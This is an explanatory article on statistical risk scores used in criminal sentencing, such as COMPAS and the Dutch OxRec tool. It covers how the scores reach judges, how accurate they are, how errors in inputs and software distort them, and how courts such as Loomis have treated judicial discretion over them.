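# Judicial discretion and AI sentencing recommendations based on imperfect data

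## How a risk score or recommendation reaches the sentencing judge

Criminal courts in several countries give the sentencing judge a statistical estimate of how likely the defendant is to offend again. This estimate, called a risk score, is a number or category that a formula produces from facts about the person, such as age and past convictions. Some tools also recommend an action, such as probation instead of prison. The judge can follow the recommendation or depart from it, and researchers call a departure an override.

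*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) lists 27 American states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. Dutch probation services have used a tool named OxRec about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026).

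### One case, from arrest to sentence

*Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), a Michigan Department of Corrections manual for judges and lawyers, includes a worked example with a real offence and an invented name, Jason McDonald. On 13 January 2015, police stopped McDonald near a garage from which he had just pushed a snow blower. He pleaded guilty to breaking and entering on 1 May. Before the sentencing hearing on 26 May, a probation agent had to write a pre-sentence report, which describes the defendant and the offence for the judge.

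The agent worked from records and an interview. The records showed seven earlier felony convictions and sixteen misdemeanours. In the interview, McDonald talked about his friends (more than half had been arrested), his drug use, his limited work history and his housing. He said he had lived at his grandmother's address for six years.

The same interview supplied the answers for COMPAS, a commercial risk and needs assessment from the company Equivant. Michigan had begun completing COMPAS alongside every pre-sentence report in February 2014, mainly to save labour, because the two interviews covered many of the same topics. COMPAS rates the risk of arrest for a violent felony within three years, and of arrest for a non-violent felony, as low, medium or high. It also rates "needs", such as substance abuse or unstable housing, that might lead a person to reoffend. Michigan's report format has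 a grid for the needs. McDonald's grid, dated 8 May, shows nine of eleven needs as "Highly Probable" and two, including residential instability, as "Unlikely".

That same day the agent phoned the grandmother's house. A woman who said she was McDonald's aunt but would not give her name told the agent that he had not lived there before going to jail or after his release. The agent could not reach the grandmother to check. The narrative in the finished report, dated 12 May, notes the contradiction as a concern, but the grid still rates unstable housing as unlikely, presumably based on what McDonald had said.

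The proposed sentence came from Michigan's sentencing guidelines, which assign points for the defendant's record and for the offence. McDonald had 75 points for the record and 11 for the offence, which gave a range of 19 to 47 months. Ten of the 11 offence points reflect a pattern of three crimes, one of them a dismissed armed robbery charge. The agent recommended a prison term of 2 to 15 years, which the report describes as the low end of the guidelines. According to the department, COMPAS results shaped the supervision plan and did not determine the choice between prison and probation. The judge nevertheless received the COMPAS results, the guidelines scores and the recommendation in one document.

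### Scores, recommendations and sentence lengths

McDonald's file shows why it helps to distinguish three kinds of output. A score alone, such as OxRec's, estimates a likelihood without recommending anything. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the tool gives one percentage for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending, within one year and within two. It also sorts people into risk bands. For any reoffending within two years, below 30% is low and 50% or more is high. The result goes into an appendix to the probation officer's advice, which the defendant, the prosecutor and the judge receive.

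Other tools use a rule to turn the score into a recommendation. On Virginia's worksheet for drug and property offenders, a person who scores below a cutoff is recommended for diversion, which means a sentence served outside prison or, in some cases, a shorter stay in a local jail. According to *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article in the journal *Judicature*, Virginia had abolished parole and needed to free prison space, so it set a target of diverting the lowest-risk 25% of these prison-bound offenders. Its sentencing commission placed the cutoff where judges would meet that target if they always followed the recommendation. A "low risk" label in Virginia therefore reflects a policy about prison capacity as well as a prediction.

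A proposed sentence length is also a recommendation, but it does not have to be based on a risk score. Michigan's range of 19 to 47 months came from guideline points. In Virginia, the prison term recommended under the guidelines does not change for anyone whose risk score is above the diversion cutoff.

### What is inside the tools

Scholars usually discuss these tools under the heading of artificial intelligence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on AI and judges, point out that most of the tools now in use are built on older statistical methods and involve no machine learning. They amount to weighted checklists:

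- COMPAS combines records with interview answers. A fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019) on its bail version quotes a description of the score as "a weighted linear combination of risk factors".
- LSI-R, a checklist from the 1990s, is among the most widely used tools for sentencing and probation anywhere. In LS/CMI, a tool from the same family, every item counts equally, according to ARC Lab's *How Risk Scores Are Built*.
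- The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a bail tool. It assigns points for nine facts, and APPR, an American pretrial reform project, describes how the points become two scales from 1 to 6, for missing court and for a new arrest, plus a warning flag for violence.
- OxRec adds up the weighted answers to 13 multiple-choice questions on matters such as age, previous offences, education and health. Dutch probation services decided to pause it in early 2026, after a critical report from the justice inspectorate.
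- Virginia's worksheet for larceny uses five facts: age, gender, prior adult felony convictions, prior adult incarcerations, and whether the person was on probation or under some similar restraint at the time of the offence.

Most tools combine records with a questionnaire that an official administers, as the news site The Appeal explains, while the PSA uses only records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working machine-learning system, which belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board and used a random forest, a method that pools the predictions of many decision trees. They suggest that machine learning has little to offer here because it helps most with rich data such as images, audio or text, and a criminal-risk file contains little more than age, record, charges and employment.

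A simple risk formula is not always public. OxRec's developers published their whole formula, but Equivant has released only limited documentation for COMPAS, so researchers have had to reconstruct how it works.

### How well the scores predict

The share of correct predictions can be a very misleading measure of a risk score's accuracy. If fewer than 5% of a group reoffend, a rule that predicts "no" for everyone will be right more than 95% of the time, but it won't help a judge distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. Researchers therefore rely mostly on the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

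Suppose two people who reoffended had scores of 70% and 40%, and two who did not had scores of 50% and 20%. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender gives four pairs. The reoffender has the higher score in three of them (70 against 50, 70 against 20, 40 against 20) and the lower score in one (40 against 50), so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75.

Halving all four scores would leave their order and the AUC unchanged, but each percentage would mean something quite different to a judge. A second measure, calibration, checks the percentages themselves by comparing predicted rates with actual ones. If a tool scores 100 people at 20% and about 20 of them reoffend, it is well calibrated at that level. If 40 reoffend, the judge sees a score that is half the real risk.

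Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 across six bail tools. For sentencing tools, the main source is *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022), which gathered 36 validation studies covering nearly 600,000 people. Independent studies with more than 500 participants found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. Across studies of every size, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a range of 0.42 to 0.82. Small studies and studies co-written by a tool's developers tended to report higher AUCs. LSI-R, which had the most independent evidence, scored between 0.58 and 0.69. Fazel and colleagues quote 0.76 for OxRec, but that figure comes from a study by Fazel and others who built the tool.

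An AUC of 0.65 means that, given one person who reoffends and one who does not, the tool ranks the wrong person as riskier roughly a third of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but a weak basis for confidence about any one defendant. Virginia's worksheet does worse, at 0.579. Stevenson and Doleac tested a more sophisticated method, a random forest trained on the same cases with many more inputs, and it reached only 0.591. They think accuracy is limited because everyone on the worksheet has a low-level, non-violent conviction, which leaves fewer large differences in risk to detect.

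In Virginia's own revalidation of its worksheet, 19% of "low risk" property offenders had a new felony conviction within three years of release, compared with 38% of the "higher-risk" group. The worksheet separates the two groups, but the "higher-risk" category can hide the fact that most people in it had no new felony conviction during that period.

There is very little evidence on calibration. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported it, both for Static-99, a tool for sexual offenders. In one of them, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as were later recorded. Because nobody can observe every crime, nearly all these studies also count arrests or convictions instead. These proxy outcomes depend on what police detect as well as on what people do. For most sentencing tools, then, judges have no published evidence to check whether a figure such as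 "30%" is right.

### What the judge has that the formula lacks

The case for leaving the decision with a judge rests largely on the judge having information that the tool lacks. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework, the tool's prediction is *f*(*X*), a function only of the recorded facts entered into it, *X*, such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge can read *X* too, and can also take in unrecorded facts, *U*, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. But the judge is also exposed to noise, *ε*, which includes the judge's own fatigue and cues that stand out but predict little, such as a defendant's demeanour. The judge's prediction is therefore *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*).

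The judge therefore has more information than the formula, but also more distractions. Whether this improves decisions overall depends on how much *U* adds, how much *ε* takes away, and how consistently the judge combines them, since a formula treats identical inputs identically. The framework also separates three research questions that people often confuse: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether a judge decides better with it than without it. A tool could predict better than judges and still improve nothing, because judges ignore it or override it in the wrong cases.

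Predicting risk is only part of a sentencing judge's job. A judge may punish an offender because he deserves it, in proportion to his blame. A judge may also aim to prevent future crime by deterring the offender and others, keeping a dangerous person away from the public, or rehabilitating the offender. Risk matters a great deal to some of these aims but hardly at all to what the offender deserves. The usual compromise is "limiting retributivism", which *Assessing Risk* traces to the legal scholar Norval Morris. Under this approach, the sentence cannot exceed what the offender deserves, but risk may influence the choice within that limit. If a burglary deserves at most three years, a low score could justify probation, but a high one could not justify four years. Wisconsin's Supreme Court was similarly cautious in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which lets judges consider a COMPAS score provided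 that it does not determine the sentence.

This mixture of aims makes sentencing hard to study. When a judge imprisons someone with a low risk score, the judge may think the score is wrong, or may accept it and believe the crime deserves prison anyway. Researchers cannot tell which from the sentence alone. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem, and it is much smaller at bail, where the law in some places allows the judge to consider only the risk that the defendant will flee or be rearrested.

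A further difficulty, the selective labels problem, affects both settings. Researchers can see whether a released person reoffends, but not what a jailed person would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants with the same score, and 12 of the 60 are rearrested. The true rate for the other 40 could be higher than 20%, because the judge may have jailed them for something outside the record, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Some bail courts make this problem easier to study because they assign cases at random to judges who differ in leniency. The extra people whom a lenient judge releases provide some evidence of what a stricter judge's detainees would have done. For these reasons, much of the best evidence on judges and risk scores comes from bail, and applying it to sentencing requires care.

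The framework takes *X* as it stands in the file, but *X* can be wrong, which raises the question of how much the judge's final say is worth when it is. In McDonald's case, the formula's input was a stable address, and the judge also had a secondhand report of a phone call. That call might have exposed a bad input, or it might have been only an unverified remark from a relative who would not give her name. Even a judge who believed it could not rerun COMPAS from the bench to see what it changed. Many errors come with no such call, and if the criminal record itself is wrong, the judge's decision and the formula's output both rest on the same mistake.

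## How errors in records, data and software change a score

The harm a wrong input does depends on the weight the formula gives it. Equivant keeps COMPAS's weights secret, but OxRec's are public, so anyone can trace how an error on a probation officer's screen changes the percentage that a Dutch judge reads. OxRec is also a useful example because the Dutch probation services ran it on faulty software for about seven years.

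### A wrong answer about one person

OxRec's software adds the weights of a person's 13 answers to get a total, *T*. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, give the formulas that turn this total into a percentage. For the risk that a Dutch prisoner will reoffend in any way within two years of release, the calculation is:

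*k* = exp(0.8604 × *T*)

risk = 1 − 0.4450^*k*

The number 0.4450 is the chance that someone whose total is zero has no new conviction during the two years. The formula is a proportional-hazards model, which means that each answer multiplies the person's rate of reoffending by a fixed factor, whatever the other answers are.

Suppose a prisoner who does not misuse drugs has a correct score of 40%, and so a 60% chance of no new conviction. The weight for drug misuse is 0.571. If the officer clicks "yes" by mistake, *k* is multiplied by exp(0.8604 × 0.571), or about 1.63. The chance of no new conviction drops to 0.60^1.63, or 43%, and the score rises to 57%. This moves him from the middle of the medium band into the high band, which starts at 50%.

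A judge who sees only "57%, high" cannot spot this kind of error. In Jason McDonald's case, the judge could learn that his address was in doubt only because the agent had phoned the house and written down the reply. McDonald knew where he lived, and defendants are usually the people best placed to catch a wrong entry. Their right to be sentenced on accurate information therefore depends on whether they can see the answers used to calculate the score as well as the score itself. But a defendant has little reason to point out a mistake that lowers his score.

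An officer can also enter a wrong answer while following the instructions exactly. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), gives the example of employment. OxRec's developers counted a person as employed if he did at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch probation officers also count volunteering and looking after children. The weight still reflects the effect of paid work, so a volunteer presumably gets credit that the original data do not support. Neither the client nor the officer would notice the error, because the answer is true by the Dutch definition. The inspectorate found that the Dutch definitions differ from the originals for 11 of the 13 questions.

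### Facts that the form leaves out

The original OxRec had two more questions than the Dutch version. One asked about severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch records used to test the tool didn't cover this, so the developers answered "no" for everyone because they considered such illness rare. About 3% of the original Swedish sample had it.

The same setting went into the software that probation officers use. An officer who knows that a client has psychosis has nowhere to enter it, so the client's score comes out too low. Fazel and colleagues list the variable as missing only from their formulas for violent reoffending, so the error should affect only the violence score. The form still asks about psychological problems in general, and a judge who sees that question could easily assume that the score already accounts for the psychosis.

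The other missing question was about migration background. The probation services left it out on purpose, because the Dutch constitution forbids discrimination by ethnicity. The developers kept the question's weight but gave everyone 30.75% of it, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background.

That weight is negative (−0.1275 for any reoffending), so a migration background slightly lowers the score in the full Swedish model. For two Dutch prisoners whom the full model would put at 40%, the averaged version gives about 39% to the one without a migration background and about 42% to the one with it. The effect is small, but it disadvantages the group the change was meant to protect.

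Fazel and colleagues, who developed the tool, point out that giving everyone the same value only adds a constant to each total, which makes no difference once the formula has a new baseline. That is true of the average across a population, but Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid objects that probation officers apply the tool to individuals, and the constant is the wrong value for someone with psychosis. The inspectorate proposes removing the variable and recalculating all the other weights, since each weight depends on which other variables are in the model. The probation services could have done this before they introduced the tool, or later with the data they had collected since 2018.

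Although OxRec left out migration background, the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that its neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for it, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The probation services replied that the neighbourhood score changes the result by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectorate argued that this small effect counts against using the score. Dutch human rights standards allow such a variable only under strict conditions, including that it substantially improves the tool, and a variable with almost no effect is unlikely to do that.

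A missing fact is probably the easiest of these faults for a judge to deal with. Anyone who compares the list of questions with a psychiatric report can see that the questions leave out psychosis and that the violence score is too low, although it is harder to tell by how much.

### Old data from another population

OxRec's weights come from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. By 2025 the Dutch probation services were using them for Dutch prisoners, for convicted people who were not in prison, and for suspects who had not yet been convicted.

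Before introducing the tool, the probation services asked its developers to test it on Dutch data. Fazel and colleagues used records from 2011 and 2012 on 9,072 people leaving prison and 6,329 people who were not in prison. The Dutch prisoners were more likely than the Swedish ones to use drugs (30% against 23%), and their most recent offence was more likely to be violent (54% against 38%). Yet fewer of them reoffended within two years (44% against 59%). Of the Dutch people who were not in prison, 28% reoffended. The tool's Swedish formula therefore predicted far too many new offences, especially for people who were not in prison.

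The developers corrected for this by recalibrating the formula, which lowered the baseline risk and reduced the effect of the summed weights. Someone whose weights add up to zero has a two-year risk of 71% under the Swedish formula, but 54% under the recalibrated formula for Dutch prisoners and 43% under the one for Dutch people outside prison. Without this correction, Dutch judges would have received very inaccurate figures. Fazel and colleagues believe that other tools are being used in new places without being recalibrated.

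Recalibration corrects the average predicted risk, but it does not make the tool better at distinguishing people who reoffend from those who don't. OxRec's AUC for violent reoffending within two years was 0.76 in Sweden and 0.68 for Dutch prisoners. Fazel and colleagues suggest that differences in the samples and definitions may have contributed to the drop. They kept the Swedish weights because they aimed to test an existing tool and the recalibrated percentages matched the Dutch results well enough.

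That decision was reasonable for one study, but it is harder to defend the probation services' failure to test the tool again in the years that followed, when they used it more than 43,500 times a year. According to the Algorithm Register, a new validation is now under way.

The evidence is weaker for the tools used in the Netherlands to assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the main one, STATIC-99R, draws on mostly North American data from 1957 to 2007. Researchers have tested it on Dutch offenders, but they used data from 1995 to 2002 and did not check its calibration. The probation services' documents showed no Dutch test of two companion tools, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007.

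The threshold for a label also differs between tools. "High" on STATIC-99R begins at a risk of 19.6%, while "high" on OxRec begins at 50% for any reoffending and 30% for violence. Officers who use STATIC-99R see the label without a percentage. A judge who reads "high" in two reports could be looking at very different risks.

Detecting outdated weights takes the later records of thousands of people, not just one defendant's case, and probation officers often never learn whether their own clients reoffended. A defence lawyer can still ask where a tool's data came from and when anyone last tested it locally.

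### Arrests and convictions in place of crimes

Fazel and colleagues tested OxRec against new convictions, and Michigan's version of COMPAS predicts arrests. Convictions and arrests are proxies for reoffending, and they become misleading when police catch some groups of offenders more often than others.

Suppose that 100 people return from prison to each of two neighbourhoods, and that 30 in each group commit a new crime. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 20 of the 30, but arrest only 10 of the 30 in the second. A tool built on these arrests will give the first group a risk of 20% and the second a risk of 10%, although both reoffended at the same rate. If researchers then test the tool against arrests in the same two places, it will look well calibrated, because the test data contain the same distortion. Heavy policing can also raise a person's score in two ways, by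 lengthening their record and by making people with similar records look more likely to be rearrested.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reanalysed COMPAS scores and later arrests that the news organisation ProPublica had collected in Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS mainly for pretrial release, not sentencing. Using methods meant to separate causes from correlations, they found that race itself raised the scores and that common statistical models increased the racial bias already in the data.

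More broadly, the paper disputes the belief that a fairer tool must be less accurate. Researchers usually measure accuracy by how well a tool predicts rearrest. If rearrests exaggerate how often Black people reoffend, a correction that makes the tool worse at predicting rearrest could make it better at predicting crime.

Sam Corbett-Davies and other researchers instead attribute part of the COMPAS gap to Black defendants having more previous arrests, which the researchers treat as a sign of higher risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested.

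The distortion in rearrest records seems a good reason not to treat rearrest as a true measure of reoffending, but without figures for actual offending, neither side can show how large the distortion is. The same problem affects ProPublica's best-known finding, that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly labelled higher risk, because "did not reoffend" there means that the records showed no new offence. Equivant keeps its COMPAS formula secret, so models that other people train on the Broward data are only a stand-in for COMPAS.

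When a tool predicts arrests or convictions as a proxy for crimes, checking a defendant's file will not show how far the two differ, because every entry may be correct. Researchers can look for the difference by comparing arrests with other evidence, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered or committed. More simply, a judge can read "40%" as the chance of a new arrest or conviction, whichever the tool predicts.

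### Mistakes in the software

OxRec has one formula for people in detention and another for people who are not, because the second group reoffends less. When Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid examined the probation services' program code in 2025, it found three defects that had been there since the tool came into use in 2018:

- The software had the two formulas the wrong way round. It used the prisoners' formula for people who were not detained, and the other formula for prisoners.
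- It treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, these people got the prisoners' formula after all, so the two mistakes cancelled out.
- In the formula for any reoffending, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The wrong drug weight had little effect on scores. If a prisoner misuses drugs and his correct risk is 40%, the error makes his total too low by 0.059, which multiplies *k* by exp(−0.8604 × 0.059), or about 0.95. His chance of no new conviction becomes 0.60^0.95, or 61.5%, and his score falls from 40% to 38.5%. A change this small moves someone to a different risk band only if he was already very close to a cutoff.

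The swap did far more. For people who are not detained, the correct formula for any reoffending within two years is:

risk = 1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × *T*)

A prisoner with a correct score of 40% has a total of about −0.535. The formula for people who are not detained converts that total to 32%. This calculation leaves out the question on length of detention, which only the prisoners' formula uses. The same calculation for other people, with all their answers held fixed, gives these results.

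| Person | Correct two-year risk | Risk after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Detained six months or more | 55% (high) | 43% (medium) |
| Detained six months or more | 40% (medium) | 32% (medium) |
| Detained six months or more | 35% (medium) | 28% (low) |
| Not detained | 28% (low) | 35% (medium) |
| Not detained | 40% (medium) | 51% (high) |

The swap therefore gave long-term prisoners lower risk scores than the tool's own formula would have, and gave people outside prison higher ones. It changed the violence score less because the two formulas for that score are more similar. Someone whose weights add up to zero has a two-year risk of violence of 22% under one formula and 18% under the other.

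### What the 21% figure measures

To estimate the overall effect, the inspectorate ran a computer simulation of every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated each score twice, once correctly and once as the probation services' software did. The faulty version reflected both the two missing questions and the coding mistakes, so the results do not show the effect of the software alone.

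The software put about 21% of combinations in the wrong risk band for any reoffending (14.4% too low and 6.7% too high) and about 6% in the wrong band for violence. Its risk percentages were never exactly right. It understated the risk of any reoffending in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and overstated it in the rest, by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points.

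These are shares of possible combinations, and real clients are not spread evenly over them. The simulation gives a woman of 70 with a high income and two years in detention the same weight as a young man with a short sentence, though probation officers surely see many more such young men. This may explain much of the 75%, because three of the form's four answers for length of detention are six months or more, and that is the group whose scores the swap lowered.

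In the very different sample that Fazel and colleagues used for the Dutch test, about 13% of people had been in prison for six months or more, and 41% were not prisoners at all. Nearly all the rest were short-term prisoners, whom the swap did not affect. If the probation services' clients since 2018 have been at all similar, the swap raised the scores of many more people than it lowered. The weak drug weight and the missing question on psychosis tended to lower scores, so the net effect is uncertain. The claim that the software mostly understated risk has firm support only for the simulated combinations.

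Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), an English version of the press release, puts the share of recommendations with a wrongly assessed risk at "approximately a quarter", a figure that does not appear in the full report. The press office may have counted combinations in which at least one of the two bands was wrong. That share would be about 26% if errors in the two bands were independent, but the inspectorate has not explained its figure.

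The Tweede Kamer (lower house) record *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026) shows that a member of parliament repeated the "quarter" in a written question and that the State Secretary for Justice and Security answered with the 21% and 6%. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", which is a different claim, because the simulation compared faulty software with correct software and compared neither with what people went on to do.

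### From the faulty score to the court

The faulty scores reached judges. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found 97 published court decisions that mention an OxRec estimate. It did not study whether the errors changed any probation advice or how prosecutors and judges weighed that advice.

A probation officer could in principle have corrected a wrong score before it reached the court. In 2023 and 2024, officers' final assessments agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases. But the software showed officers the OxRec result just before they entered their assessment, and a training podcast had told them that their unaided judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. The inspectorate could not tell how many would have reached the same view without the tool.

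The Dutch government says nobody can now find out what effect the errors had, because all advice rests on a human judgement that no one can reconstruct afterwards. It makes this argument in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026) records that the State Secretary answered no when asked whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably received heavier punishment because of an algorithm's estimate. This is weak reassurance, because by the government's own account such a case would be almost impossible to prove. Jessica Westerik, the director of the largest probation organisation, told Dutch television that she could not rule out early releases or longer sentences, but thought the likelihood very low.

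The inspectorate warned the probation services in July 2025. The services corrected the swap that autumn but did not suspend OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The State Secretary said the delay was because officers first needed new working arrangements to keep up the quality of their advice. Officers have since assessed risk without OxRec, using checks such as a second reader. The probation services intend to bring the tool back after a complete check of the software, and the government promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

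A judge had almost no chance of discovering the swap. The reports showed a plausible percentage and a matching label, and even the officers could not see the weights on their screens. The probation services could have caught it with a very basic test, by entering a few invented people, calculating their scores by hand from the published formula, and comparing the results. The inspectorate found that the services' software tests were not good enough to catch it.

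After the formulas appeared in 2019, a defence expert with a client's 13 answers could have made the same comparison, but an expert for a defendant scored by COMPAS cannot.

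## The view that the judge's final say is enough

Several American appeal courts have accepted risk scores at sentencing because the score is only advice to the judge, who decides the sentence. The argument is strongest when the score is compared with the other information a judge receives. Villasenor and Foggo (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing* that the rules keeping unreliable evidence out of a trial are often missing at sentencing. A judge may hear about unproven charges, second-hand remarks and a probation officer's impressions. Jason McDonald's judge was told about a dismissed robbery charge and an unnamed aunt's statements, alongside the COMPAS results. It would be odd to admit all that and exclude a score that researchers can at least test against later arrests.

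Without the score, a judge who wants to protect the public would still have to guess who will reoffend. A wrong score always affects the sentence if the judge must follow it, but an advisory one does so only if the judge accepts it. A person can also notice things that a formula cannot detect, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name.

The idea has had influential support. Villasenor and Foggo quote a 2017 draft of a model sentencing code from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars. The draft endorses statistical risk tools and would let sentencing commissions build them into guidelines once the tools prove reliable enough.

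### State v. Loomis

The leading case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which let the judge consider them at sentencing.

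The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS chart that rated Loomis's risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending on a scale of 1 to 10. All three ratings were high. In the same report, the state's corrections department cautioned that the scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge, Scott Horne, to use them in choosing the sentence.

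Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record on supervision) and the risk tools. He sentenced Loomis to eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused, saying he had used the scores to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

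On appeal, Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways. He first claimed that it violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that made COMPAS, kept the weights secret, so Loomis could not check how COMPAS had calculated his scores. The court replied that he could check the inputs. His copy of the COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers, including twelve earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could also argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

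Loomis also argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence and that COMPAS describes groups. The court accepted that a sentence based on the score alone would raise this problem. The corrections department's guidance says that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. But the department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use the same kind of discretion.

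The last claim was that COMPAS improperly took gender into account. The two sides could not agree on how it did so, because the method was secret. The court held that including gender makes the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender.

Wisconsin judges may therefore consider a COMPAS score, for example when they look for low-risk offenders to divert from prison or set the conditions of probation. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determining factor in deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score has to list the limits on its use, together with five warnings:

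- The company has used trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs its factors and calculates its scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can pick out high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a test of it on a Wisconsin population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
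- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Horne had seen the department's caution but not these warnings when he sentenced Loomis. The court upheld the sentence because it concluded that Horne had given the scores little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer had conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS.

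Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack clarified that judges may *consider* COMPAS but not *rely* on it, since reliance would violate due process. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to explain a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

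### Indiana and Virginia

Six years earlier, the Indiana Supreme Court had been more enthusiastic in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik was 20 when he pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. His LSI-R score of 41 put him in the "High Risk/Needs" category. The trial judge mentioned the result twice while sentencing him to six years, two of them suspended.

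The Indiana court held that judges should consider such scores if possible, but only to supplement other evidence. A score can help the judge decide how an offender serves the sentence, such as whether to suspend part of it or order treatment, but it cannot count as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance, which is a formal reason for a longer or shorter sentence. One reason for this limit is that LSI-R includes a probation officer's subjective ratings, such as how much some part of a person's life needs to improve, and a judge may see the same facts differently. The court left the weight of the score to the "sound discernment and discretion of trial judges".

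The limit applies to low scores as well as high ones. *J.S. v. State* (2010), a summary by the Indiana Office of Court Services, describes a companion case decided the same day, in which a defendant complained that the trial court had not treated his relatively low LSI-R score as mitigating. Under the rule in *Malenchik*, a low score is not a mitigating circumstance.

In *Christopher Drew Brooks v. Commonwealth of Virginia*, decided by the Court of Appeals of Virginia in 2004, the risk score had changed the recommended sentence. Brooks pleaded guilty to statutory rape. The state's guidelines recommended 7 to 16 months in custody, but his score on a risk tool for sexual offences raised the top of the range to 24 months. The judge gave him 18 months to serve, two months more than the original maximum.

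The ACLU of Virginia, a civil liberties group that filed a brief supporting Brooks, said he was 19 at the time of the offence. It said he got a high-risk score because he was under 35 and not regularly employed, and that the guidelines would have recommended no prison for a 36-year-old man. The court held that the guidelines do not bind judges, that the sentence was within the legal limits, and that the trial judge had properly used his discretion. It did not discuss whether counting age or employment was fair.

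That answer would defeat almost any complaint about a score, even a complaint that an input was wrong, because a court can always say that a judge who was free to ignore the score chose the sentence himself. But none of these three appeals depended on a specific wrong answer on the form, so the courts did not have to decide what a judge should do about one.

### A human who can correct the inputs

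*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the human's role in more detail and calls it "recourse". People need a human decision-maker when the tool is wrong, when a case has unusual circumstances, and when the data about someone are incorrect and need to be changed. The paper's co-authors include Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist.

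Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue in *The Right to a Glass Box* that a judge can do the last of these properly only if the tool is a "glass box", meaning that people can see and understand its factors and weights. One of their examples is the formula that New Mexico used at bail hearings to score the risk of new criminal activity. It has a maximum of 13 points, including 2 for being 22 or younger, 3 for having had another charge pending at the time of the offence, and 1 for a past misdemeanour conviction.

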